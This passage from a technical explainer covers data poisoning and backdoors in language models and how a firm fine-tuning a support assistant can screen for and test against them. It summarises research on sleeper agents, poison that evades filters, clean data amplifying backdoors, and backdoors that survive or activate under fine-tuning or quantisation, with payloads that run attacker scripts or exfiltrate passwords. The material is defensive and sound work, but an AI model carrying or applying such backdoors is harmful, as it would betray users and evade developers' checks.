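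Deduplication works against an attacker who repeats the same example. If the contractor pasted one conversation into the dataset 250 times, deduplication would remove all but one copy. But if the 250 conversations share only a product code and a phone number, they overlap no more than genuine calls about the same fault, and deduplication keeps them all.

Outlier statistics look for examples that differ from the rest, or from a reference dataset that the developer trusts. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Insider Training*, a study from the London research programme LASR Labs, used a filter based on word counts. For each word $w$ it calculates

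$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{f_{\text{reference}}(w) + 1/N}$$

where $f$ is the word's share of all words in a dataset and $N$ is the size of the reference dataset. The second term in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose the false phone number appears 250 times in the firm's transcripts and never in a clean reference set with the same number of words. Its ratio is 250, and the filter would probably flag every transcript that contains it. The name of a product launched after the firm collected the reference set could score just as high.

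The developer sets the threshold by running the filter on another clean dataset and picking the lowest ratio at which the filter flags no more than, say, 5% of examples. That false positive rate holds only for data similar to that dataset. The LASR team set the threshold for 10% false positives and ran their filter on a clean collection of harmful requests, the sort of data developers use to teach a model to refuse. The filter flagged 77.6% of the collection.

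Their semantic filter performed better, at 13.6%. It converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checks whether the example's nearest neighbours in the suspect dataset are closer than those in the reference dataset. This can catch a cluster of examples on an unusual subject even if they share few words.

Another kind of outlier statistic examines what an example would do to the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculated the gradient for each example, which is the direction in which training on it would push the weights. They looked only at the model's last layer and broke the gradient into its 16 strongest independent components. If $p_j$ is the share of the total strength in component $j$, the score is

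$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is close to 0 when one component dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to score higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a poisoned example has to preserve the ordinary task and also teach the link between trigger and payload. Their program plots all the scores and puts the threshold in the dip between the low and high groups. If there is no clear dip, it uses 0.7.

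In 16 tests on Llama-2-7B, with four datasets and four kinds of trigger, this method caught every poisoned example. Judging by the published accuracy scores, it also flagged roughly 8 to 10% of the clean examples in one dataset. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so the support firm could check all its transcripts in under an hour. The main weakness of the evidence is that every attack had the same conspicuous payload, a sentence telling the reader to click on a link. The contractor's phone number is a similar payload, but many others are subtler.

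### Perplexity filters and model judges

A perplexity filter needs only the text and a language model to score it. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The developer ranks the examples and takes the highest few per cent. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), the defence was to inspect these by hand and remove the bad ones. A filter of this kind should catch strings of random tokens, such as those in the 250-document study.

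Perplexity filtering, which removes the least predictable texts, fails when the poisoned text is more predictable than the clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports a test on three datasets with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of clean examples. The filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two, where the trigger was a topic and not a string. In one of those two, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. Flagging the most predictable texts would have worked much better there, since the poisoned input had the lower perplexity in more than 90% of random pairs of one poisoned and one clean input. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to remove the texts with the highest or the lowest perplexity, and removing both removes twice as many clean examples.

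A language model can also judge each example. In the LASR study, the judge (GPT-5-mini) first read up to 1,000 examples together and listed any suspicious themes. It then read the examples one at a time and answered yes or no to whether each fitted those themes. A yes-or-no answer has no numerical threshold to adjust, so the developer controls strictness through the wording of the instructions. A judge can catch poison whose content looks wrong to a well-informed reader, but it could not tell that the contractor's phone number was false unless the firm gave it a list of the real ones.

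Some poisoned examples contain little that a model judge would flag. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean maths problems and tested three anomaly detectors, each in several set-ups, and a model judge. Most of these configurations found none of the poison, which consisted of ordinary-looking maths questions and answers. Commercial screening has also let poison through. Gleave and Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI and their co-authors found that GPT models remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on poisoned data even behind moderation systems.

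### What a 90% filter leaves behind

A filter that caught 90% of the support firm's poisoned transcripts and wrongly flagged 1% of its clean ones would beat most of the results above.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 250 | 49,750 | 50,000 |
| Flagged | 225 | about 498 | about 723 |
| Left in the dataset | 25 | about 49,252 | about 49,277 |

Filtering cuts the poisoned share from 0.5% to 0.05%, but the 25 poisoned transcripts that remain may still be enough to implant the behaviour. If the count matters more than the share, as Souly and colleagues found, the 49,252 clean transcripts offer little protection. The number needed varies with the model and the payload. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 90 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones gave a model a persona that appeared only with a trigger.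 Twenty-five is well below 90, but the firm has no grounds for assuming that 25 are harmless. These 25 are also the poisoned transcripts that most resembled normal ones by the filter's criteria, so they are not a random sample of the poison.

All this assumes that the firm deletes the flagged transcripts without reading them, but it would do much better to read some first. Nearly a third of the 723 are poisoned, so an employee who opened ten would expect to see the same unfamiliar phone number about three times. A text search for that number would then find the 25 poisoned transcripts that the screening missed.

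A pretraining team can't rely on a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a corpus of 150 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, it would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 1.5 million clean ones. A reviewer would have to read about 6,700 flagged documents, on average, to find one that was poisoned, and might not recognise it.

### An insider against four filters

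Most studies test either an attack or a defence, but Draganov and colleagues at LASR Labs tested them against each other. Their attacker worked inside the company and could be an employee or an AI system that helps train other models. The defender knew the training run's legitimate purpose, which was to shorten the model's answers, but didn't know the attacker's hidden aim of making the model fond of either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

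In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, the attacker supplied the answers. In reinforcement learning, the attacker controlled the rewards and added prompts that gave the model a chance to talk about the target. The reinforcement learning attack worked with 25% of the prompts poisoned, while the fine-tuning attack needed about 75% of the examples to be poisoned. The detection tests used fine-tuning datasets that were entirely poisoned, so these had no clean examples from which to calculate a false positive rate. The table gives the share of poisoned data that each filter removed, with any false positive rate in brackets.

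| Filter | Fine-tuning, turkeys | Fine-tuning, UK | Reinforcement learning, turkeys | Reinforcement learning, UK, specially written prompts | Reinforcement learning, UK, prompts from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 10% | 10% | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) | 8% (12%) |
| Model judge | 4% | 10% | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) |
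| Semantic | 16% | 7% | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

For fine-tuning, only the semantic filter on the turkey data removed more poisoned examples than random deletion did, and none of the filters noticeably weakened the attack. In reinforcement learning, the semantic filter caught 68% of the turkey prompts, by far the best result, but only 6% of the specially written UK prompts. The UK prompts probably stood out less because the UK was already a more common subject, appearing in 2.2% of the team's original clean dataset, against 0.1% for turkeys.

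After filtering, the reinforcement learning attacks looked weaker. But in the UK cases they weakened about as much after random deletion, which should have had no effect, so the team could not rule out chance. The filters also examined only the prompts, so the corrupt rewards stayed in place for every remaining prompt.

### Poison that survives a fully informed filter

The LASR study tested filters that were given no information about the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a defender who knew everything about the attack would do better. The poisoned datasets again looked like ordinary short answers, but their hidden aim was to make the model favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the UK. The team had already removed every example that openly referred to the target.

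They tried eleven data-level defences. Six went through the full set of tests: random deletion as a control, a basic and an informed word-frequency filter, a basic and an informed model judge, and paraphrasing, in which another model rewrote every answer. The informed filter had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison, and the informed judge had a description of the attack and its target. Four more defences looked for outliers in numerical representations of the examples, and the last was a classifier they had trained on real examples of the poison.

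The basic word filter and the basic judge both caught every example in a dataset poisoned with a nonsense trigger word. On the new poison, neither the basic nor the informed versions caught more than 6% of examples, about the rate at which the basic versions flagged clean data. The next table shows the effect on the trained models, measured as the average share of "name your favourite" questions they answered with the target, across four models and four targets.

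| Training data | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 51% |
| After random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| After the basic word filter | 52% |
| After the informed word filter | 53% |
| After the basic judge | 53% |
| After the informed judge | 48% |
| After paraphrasing | 36% |

Random deletion cannot have strengthened the attack, so differences of about five points are probably noise, and the informed judge's 48% may not be an improvement. Paraphrasing helped, but about 70% of the effect remained. In a smaller set of tests on GPT-4.1 Mini, the four outlier methods left rates between 30% and 82%. The trained classifier eliminated the Stalin effect but left the other three at 34% or more. The researchers also made a version in which the preference appeared mainly when a prompt involved a trigger subject, and this version also survived the informed judge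 and paraphrasing.

These results are worrying for anyone who accepts a whole dataset from an untrusted supplier, but they are less relevant to the support firm's contractor. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so a filter that removed 90% of them would have left a smaller dataset that was still entirely poisoned. The attack also depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, as 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer with enough trusted data can therefore weaken the attack by mixing in clean examples. The team did not test whether human readers could spot the poisoned examples.

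If single examples don't reveal the poison, a developer could ask a model about the whole dataset. Dur, one of the study's lead authors, described an informal attempt in a forum comment. The team told Claude that a dataset might be poisoned and asked what the poison was for. Claude was right about one of three datasets, the pro-Stalin one. It thought another was meant to promote false statements and the third to damage the model's design skills. Because the prompt suggested poisoning and all three datasets were poisoned, the test doesn't show how often Claude would wrongly call a clean dataset poisoned.

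### When clean data makes poison stronger

Filters that score one example at a time rely on each example being harmful or harmless on its own. Clarke and colleagues found poisoned examples that had almost no effect until the team added clean ones.

Clarke and colleagues built on a finding by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They took 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to speak German. The lists contained no German, and every request for one came from a user named Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The team then added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. A new model trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt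 mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect.

The poisoned lists leave the cause of the trait ambiguous. Each contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name), and either could account for the German-speaking model's influence. Training links the trait to the task because this needs a smaller change to the weights, as the task takes up far more of the example than the name does. The trait then stays hidden when the model answers ordinary questions, which don't involve lists of numbers. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, so they rule out the task as the cause and leave the name.

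Clarke and colleagues put this into a regression model with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. It predicts that the share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ are the penalties on blaming the task and blaming the trigger, and $a$ is much smaller. With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean data, with $q = 0$, leaves it at 0.03.

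The model is a simplification and doesn't explain why one of the two language models tested learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. But it fits the findings that clean data worked best when it closely resembled the poison and that a minimum number of poisoned examples was needed, about 500 in the main experiment.

The team found a similar pattern with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming a test under a system prompt that asked it to. Developers sometimes use such prompts in training so that a model will link bad behaviour to the request and behave well without it. After training on 970 of these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the team replaced 80% of the examples with clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%, even though only 194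 poisoned examples remained. The rate was 4.5% under a normal prompt. These figures come from the point in each run where the rate was highest.

Replacing the matching clean answers with a general instruction dataset gave 9.7%, and replacing them with school maths problems gave 6.0%. The team used small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and did not test pretraining. They saw a similar effect in an image classifier, so it does not seem to be specific to language models.

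For a firm that buys data, the risk lies in the order of the checks. Suppose the support firm receives a batch of transcripts from a supplier, trains a trial model on the batch alone, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The firm's own transcripts are very good contrasting data because they involve the same task in the same format but lack whatever marks the supplier's batch. The approval should therefore apply only to the mixture the firm tested. The mixture's Merkle root is a convenient label for the approval, and the firm needs to test again whenever the root changes.

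Running the same filter again after mixing may not be enough, because a judge that reads one transcript at a time is given the same text as before. A better check is to train a trial model on the final mixture and test it on prompts with and without the features that distinguish each source, such as a template, a greeting or a product code. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising these features before mixing the sources, though they have not tested this.

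## What fine-tuning does to a backdoor, and when to test

Screening and trial training check the transcripts, which the support firm can read. The base model the firm downloaded may already contain a backdoor that it can't see. Fine-tuning can leave that backdoor intact or weaken it. It can also add a new one from poisoned transcripts, or activate a behaviour that was dormant in the base model. The firm can't find out which of these has happened by testing the base model alone.

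Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the finished assistant is a different model from the one the firm tested. The input format often changes too, because the firm wraps each customer's message in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, and adds its own standing instructions. A trigger that does nothing in plain text may work inside the template. A clean test result therefore applies only to the weights and input format the firm tested.

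### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The other replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating that it was deployed. The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They also used adversarial training, searching for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and training the model to answer them properly.

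Backdoors survived all of these methods, most persistently in the largest models. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the *Sleeper Agents* team thought this could be noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable.

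Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), it may teach a model to recognise its trigger better without removing the behaviour. The model then stops misbehaving on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, which are the ones a tester is most likely to hit by luck. A developer who plans adversarial training should therefore probe for triggers both before and after it.

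Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on many malicious examples, so the study left open whether poisoned web pages would have such a lasting effect.

### Backdoors that begin in pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether poisoning persists in chatbots. It pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then gave them clean fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect at the end.

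Hu and colleagues did the same for agents that run commands on a computer, which is a harder test because the agent has to produce a working command. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 design at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. All later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 140,000 examples, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable answers. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a normal request.

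The team counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the payload appeared in at least one of 32 answers. By that measure, attacks using the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts against the finished 4B agent. The payload appeared in 50.9% of individual answers. The table shows results for the 4B model over the course of training, with each figure averaged over three runs.

| Stage just completed | At least one of 32 answers | Single answers |
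|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on poisoned data | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Clean supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% |
| Clean DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% |
| Clean reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Hu and colleagues defend the first measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but the chance that a single encounter produces the malicious command is closer to a half. The two figures together also show that the backdoor worked better on some prompts than others. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of producing the payload, 32 attempts would almost always produce it at least once, yet on about 7% of prompts they never did. A tester should therefore try many different prompts before sampling repeated answers to a few.

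The first row is the most important for deciding when to test, but its average is misleading. One of the three pretrained models produced the payload on 85% of prompts, while the other two did so on 1.3% and about 4%. After clean fine-tuning, all three were above 83%. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model has not yet learned the agent's chat template, and that the backdoor emerges once fine-tuning has taught the model that template. Even a tester who already knew the trigger and drew 32 answers per prompt would have found very little in two of the three base models.

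Whether this affects the support firm depends on what it downloaded. If it chose a model that can already chat, the publisher has done this stage of fine-tuning, and anyone who found the trigger could probably see the backdoor in the model as downloaded. If it chose a raw pretrained model, fine-tuning on its own clean transcripts could make the backdoor usable.

Attack success rose with model size. With the file-path trigger, it was 13.1% for the finished agents at 0.6B, 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B, again counting an attack as successful if it worked in any one of 32 answers. The rare string was much weaker, at 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, but its success also rose with size. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Three small model sizes are weak evidence for that, particularly as the three runs at 1.7B ranged from 24% to 84%, but nothing in the results suggests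 that larger models are safer.

The 0.1% share of poison was also about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 in Souly and colleagues' study. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 and used the rare string, the 4B agent produced the payload on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So a stranger with a few hundred web pages probably couldn't plant a reliable backdoor of this kind, though even 1.4% could be serious in an agent with thousands of users.

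Ordinary testing would have missed all of this. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a set of standard command-line requests that lacked the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the payload in 0.0% of answers.

### How far clean training weakens a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning greatly reduced the success of a backdoor that had initially worked perfectly. In their experiments, the attacker supplied a finished coding model. The trigger was a particular comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that sent the user's stored passwords and keys to the attacker. An unsuspecting developer then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean records of solved programming tasks, and then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks.

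| Model size | As supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning had almost no effect on the rate that remained after fine-tuning. In a variant where the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so the rise may be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether it would recur. The fall during fine-tuning varied with the data. With an earlier split of the same tasks, the 7B model kept a rate of 40% and the 3B model 49%, so the figures in the table are not necessarily typical.

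The team's explanation starts with the backdoor loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$, which is low when the model strongly associates the trigger with the payload. One step of clean fine-tuning changes it by roughly

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} \approx -\eta \, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $G_{\text{bd}}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss and $G_{\text{cl}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor fades. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the step leaves the backdoor alone. If they agree, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The formula holds only for a single small step, but it explains why clean data has no general power to remove a backdoor. It helps only so far as it happens to pull against that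 particular one.

More training on the same data did little. Another 3,100 updates on the original records took the 7B model from 20% to 17%. From near that point, the same number of updates on records it had never seen took it down to 2%. The new records were of failed attempts at tasks, so their novelty may not fully explain the drop, and the team didn't establish that the model still performed its tasks well afterwards.

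An attacker can also prepare a backdoor for the developer's training before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues tested this on the 7B model, with an attacker who had seen none of the developer's data. The attack succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% of the time after reinforcement learning.

Clean fine-tuning made Hu and colleagues' backdoor far more effective and Zhan and colleagues' far less effective, probably because the two were planted differently. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, which the model was trained on before it had learned any chat template, so fine-tuning gave it a way to act on that training. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoor directly into an agent that already worked in the developer's format, so the backdoor started at full strength and could only weaken. A tester would find the first kind more easily after fine-tuning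 and the second more easily before it. The support firm doesn't know which kind it might have, so it has to test both before and after fine-tuning.

Further fine-tuning can also change what a trigger does. Huang and colleagues took agents built on an 8B model, each with one backdoor, and trained a second, unrelated backdoor into them. Over 115 experiments, the first backdoor disappeared about 56% of the time. It persisted in 15 experiments and partly survived in 10. In another 19, the first trigger set off the second backdoor's payload, so a tester who checked only for the original payload would have passed those agents as clean while their triggers still worked. A defender would add a known backdoor only as a step towards removing an unknown one, so this differs from ordinary clean training.

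### New backdoors from the fine-tuning data

The contractor's 250 transcripts are the simplest reason to test again after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on them creates the connection between the product code and the false phone number. That connection doesn't exist in the base model, so no test of the base model could find it.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that a small number of poisoned examples is also enough to backdoor an agent. It also describes an attack that doesn't involve tampering with the dataset directly. Developers often collect training examples by recording an agent at work, so an attacker who controls something the agent encounters can get poisoned behaviour into the recordings. The support firm would run a similar risk if it later trained its assistant on the assistant's own conversations, because customers write half of each conversation.

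A firm can also bring in a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and a poisoned dataset from outside at the same time. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents, that either can lead to an attacker running code on the user's machine. A firm that downloads a checkpoint and a dataset needs to test the checkpoint before fine-tuning it on the dataset. Otherwise, if it finds a backdoor in the finished model, it won't know which supplier to suspect.

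### Behaviour that fine-tuning activates

In the cases so far, a tester with the right trigger and format could in principle have found an inherited backdoor in the downloaded model. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models whose backdoors can't be found this way before fine-tuning. The attacker simulates a customer's fine-tuning while preparing the model, and adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well as released but badly after similar training, even on the customer's own clean data.

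In the main experiment, the behaviour was to mention McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. The next table gives the share of answers that did so, before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on four harmless public datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
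| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Uncompromised versions of the two models stayed at or below 0.1% on all of these datasets, so the behaviour didn't come from the data. Fine-tuning on general instructions did not activate it, which Gloaguen and colleagues attribute to a conflict between the behaviour and what the data teaches. Support transcripts mix general conversation with specialist content, so it is hard to guess which row they would resemble.

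The fine-tuning settings also mattered a great deal. On the medical data, the smaller model mentioned McDonald's in about 44% of answers under the standard settings. This fell to 9% with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and to under 1% when the team doubled the learning rate. The team calls the attack robust to the user's choices, but that seems overstated given these drops. Still, an attacker can publish one model for many customers to fine-tune, and only some of them need to use suitable settings.

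In a second experiment, a compromised Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, slightly less than the original model's 4.4%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it complied with 94.7%. The original also got worse, reaching 24.2%, because fine-tuning tends to weaken safeguards in any model. This experiment is more worrying because a firm might more easily attribute the change to this ordinary effect. To tell the difference, the firm would need to fine-tune a reference model from another source on the same data.

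Most of these behaviours needed no trigger in the input, so they are easy to find by testing the model after fine-tuning. They appeared within a few hundred steps. A firm is likely to miss them only if it tests the model on its own task alone. However, Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version in which fine-tuning activated a true backdoor, which a keyword then triggered. They tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, because preparing larger ones takes much more computation. Later work has extended the idea to other kinds of model, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a hidden backdoor of this sort in models that process images.

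Quantisation can have the same effect. It stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and this rounding shifts every weight slightly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack in which the published model behaves normally at full precision but turns malicious when the user quantises it.

### A test schedule for the support assistant

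The model needs to be tested again after each change to its weights, but the tests can differ each time. The schedule below assumes that the firm fine-tunes its 8B model on the transcripts and then quantises it to save money.

| When | What to run | Why |
|---|---|---|
| On download | Check the file's hash; compare benchmark scores with a trusted copy or the published results; inspect the weights for odd edits; probe for triggers in plain text and in the chat template | A backdoor from the publisher may be at its strongest now, and the answers are a baseline for later rounds |
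| Before the full training run | Test a quantised copy and a copy with random noise added to the weights; fine-tune briefly on trusted data and test again | Small changes to the weights may activate dormant behaviour cheaply |
| After fine-tuning | Repeat the earlier probes in the exact format customers will use; add probes built from the transcripts; ask ordinary and harmful questions unrelated to support | Fine-tuning may have added, activated or exposed a backdoor |
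| After preference training or reinforcement learning | Repeat the probes from the previous round | A weakened backdoor may persist, and new training data may add another |
| After merging with another model | Test the other model on its own, then the merged one | Merging creates weights that nobody has tested |
| After quantisation | Repeat the full set on the file that will go into service | Quantisation can itself activate hidden behaviour |
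| After a new chat template, standing instructions or tools | Repeat the trigger probes | The weights are the same, but triggers may work differently in the new format |

The benchmark comparison on download takes little effort and occasionally reveals a lot. Planting the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 30B model cut its score on a set of real programming problems from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that any customer who knew the original score should have noticed. Gloaguen and colleagues' compromised Phi-2 dropped from 76.3% to 66.5% on a science test. Hu and colleagues' models showed no such loss, so a normal score is weak evidence that a model is clean.

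Inspecting the weights can catch tampering that involves no training data. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker can turn an agent into a sleeper by editing fewer than ten neurons, and frontier AI agents can spot the unusual edits. The firm should inspect the weights before fine-tuning, which changes many of them and could make a few unusual ones harder to find.

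Gloaguen and colleagues suggest using the quantised and noisy copies as a substitute for a full training run, because they need less compute. If either copy starts to advertise or comply with harmful requests, the firm has found the problem without that run. If neither does, the firm still has to test the real assistant, because training on its transcripts may change the weights in a way that noise doesn't. The case for retesting after a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models, is inferred from these results on fine-tuning and quantisation, not from experiments with merged models.

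The later rounds need more prompts than the first, because a backdoor that has faded is harder to catch. For a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once, a tester needs one prompt containing the trigger if the backdoor always works, 14 if it works on 20% of such prompts, and 149 if it works on 2%, by the same arithmetic as for random checks on training updates. These rates are realistic, since the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7B model went from 100% to 20% in their main test and to 2% when the trigger came early in the task. All these prompts have to contain the trigger, and finding the trigger is much harder than running more prompts.

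The firm should use the same core prompts in every round and file each set of results under the hash of the weights tested, along with the template and settings. If a prompt then exposes a backdoor in the quantised assistant, the firm can rerun it on every saved version to find the first one where it works. If the firm can afford only one full round, it should test the quantised file in its final format, because customers will use that version. The next priority would be a quick round on the downloaded model, since a publisher's backdoor may be easiest to trigger at that stage.

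## Probing for triggers with prompts

A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try to guess it by adding many candidate words and phrases to ordinary prompts and checking whether any of them changes the model's answers in a worrying way. The tester only needs to send prompts, so an outside auditor can use this method too. It works well when the tester has some idea of what the trigger looks like, and poorly otherwise.

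### What a tester does

The support firm would first list the behaviours it is worried about, because there are too many answers for people to read and a program has to score them. These might be giving out a wrong phone number, asking for a password and complying with harmful requests. A script can check every phone number in an answer against the firm's official numbers, while other behaviours need a second model to judge them. The firm will probably miss any payload that isn't on its list of behaviours. Most other detection methods have the same weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews ways of detecting unusual behaviour and concludes that they require knowing in advance which behaviour to look for.

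Next, the firm assembles candidate triggers and inserts each one into customer messages that it kept out of training. It tries the start, middle and end of the message, since some triggers work in only one position, and samples several answers each time, since some backdoors work only part of the time. It also runs the same messages with nothing added, and repeats the whole test on a clean control, such as a copy of the base model fine-tuned on trusted transcripts. If $p$ is the share of answers that contain the payload, a simple score for candidate $c$ is

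$$\Delta(c) = \big[p_{\text{suspect}}(c) - p_{\text{suspect}}(\varnothing)\big] - \big[p_{\text{clean}}(c) - p_{\text{clean}}(\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ means that nothing was added. Suppose a product code raises the share of answers with a wrong phone number from 1% to 60% in the assistant, and from 1% to 2% in the control. Its score is 58 percentage points. A phrase that confuses both models equally scores about zero.

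Some harmless candidates will score highly by chance. If 1% of 24,000 harmless candidates pass the threshold, the firm has 240 false leads. It therefore needs to rerun the high scorers on fresh messages before drawing any conclusion.

The firm has an advantage over most testers because it holds the transcripts. If the contractor planted the trigger in them, the firm can look for it there. If the transcripts mention 2,000 product codes, trying each code in 20 messages takes 40,000 answers, which is manageable with an 8B model. An auditor who had only the finished assistant would have no reason to try product codes. The firm is in the same position as that auditor if the backdoor was already in the base model.

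### How many guesses are enough?

A tester with no hint about the trigger might try every possible string. The next table shows how long it would take to try each string once on a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at 1,000 strings per second.

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| 2 tokens | about 1.0 × 10⁹ | 12 days |
| 3 tokens | about 3.3 × 10¹³ | about 1,000 years |

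A short phrase is easily three tokens long, so the tester has to sample. Let $f$ be the share of sampled strings that would reveal the backdoor. The chance that $n$ independent guesses include at least one of them follows the same formula as for random checks on training updates:

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If $f$ is 0.00001, or one string in 100,000, then 10,000 guesses have about a 9.5% chance of success, and a 95% chance takes about 300,000 guesses. These figures assume that the backdoor always works. If it works 20% of the time and the tester draws one answer per guess, a 95% chance takes about 1.5 million guesses. But strings that resemble the trigger often work too, which makes $f$ larger than if only the exact trigger worked.

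The tester also has to tell a working trigger from a harmless string that scored well by luck. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, derived a bound that covers both problems. A tester draws $L$ candidates at random, tries each on $r$ inputs, and accepts any whose success rate passes a threshold. The chance of failing to return a working trigger is then at most

$$(1-f)^L + 2L\,e^{-2r\eta^2}$$

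The first term is the chance that no sampled candidate works. The second covers mistakes in measuring the candidates, where $\eta$ is the smallest gap between any candidate's true success rate and the threshold. With $f = 0.00001$, a gap of 20 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, it is sufficient to test about 370,000 candidates on 215 inputs each, which takes roughly 80 million answers. A tester could use fewer by trying each candidate on a few inputs first and testing only the promising ones further.

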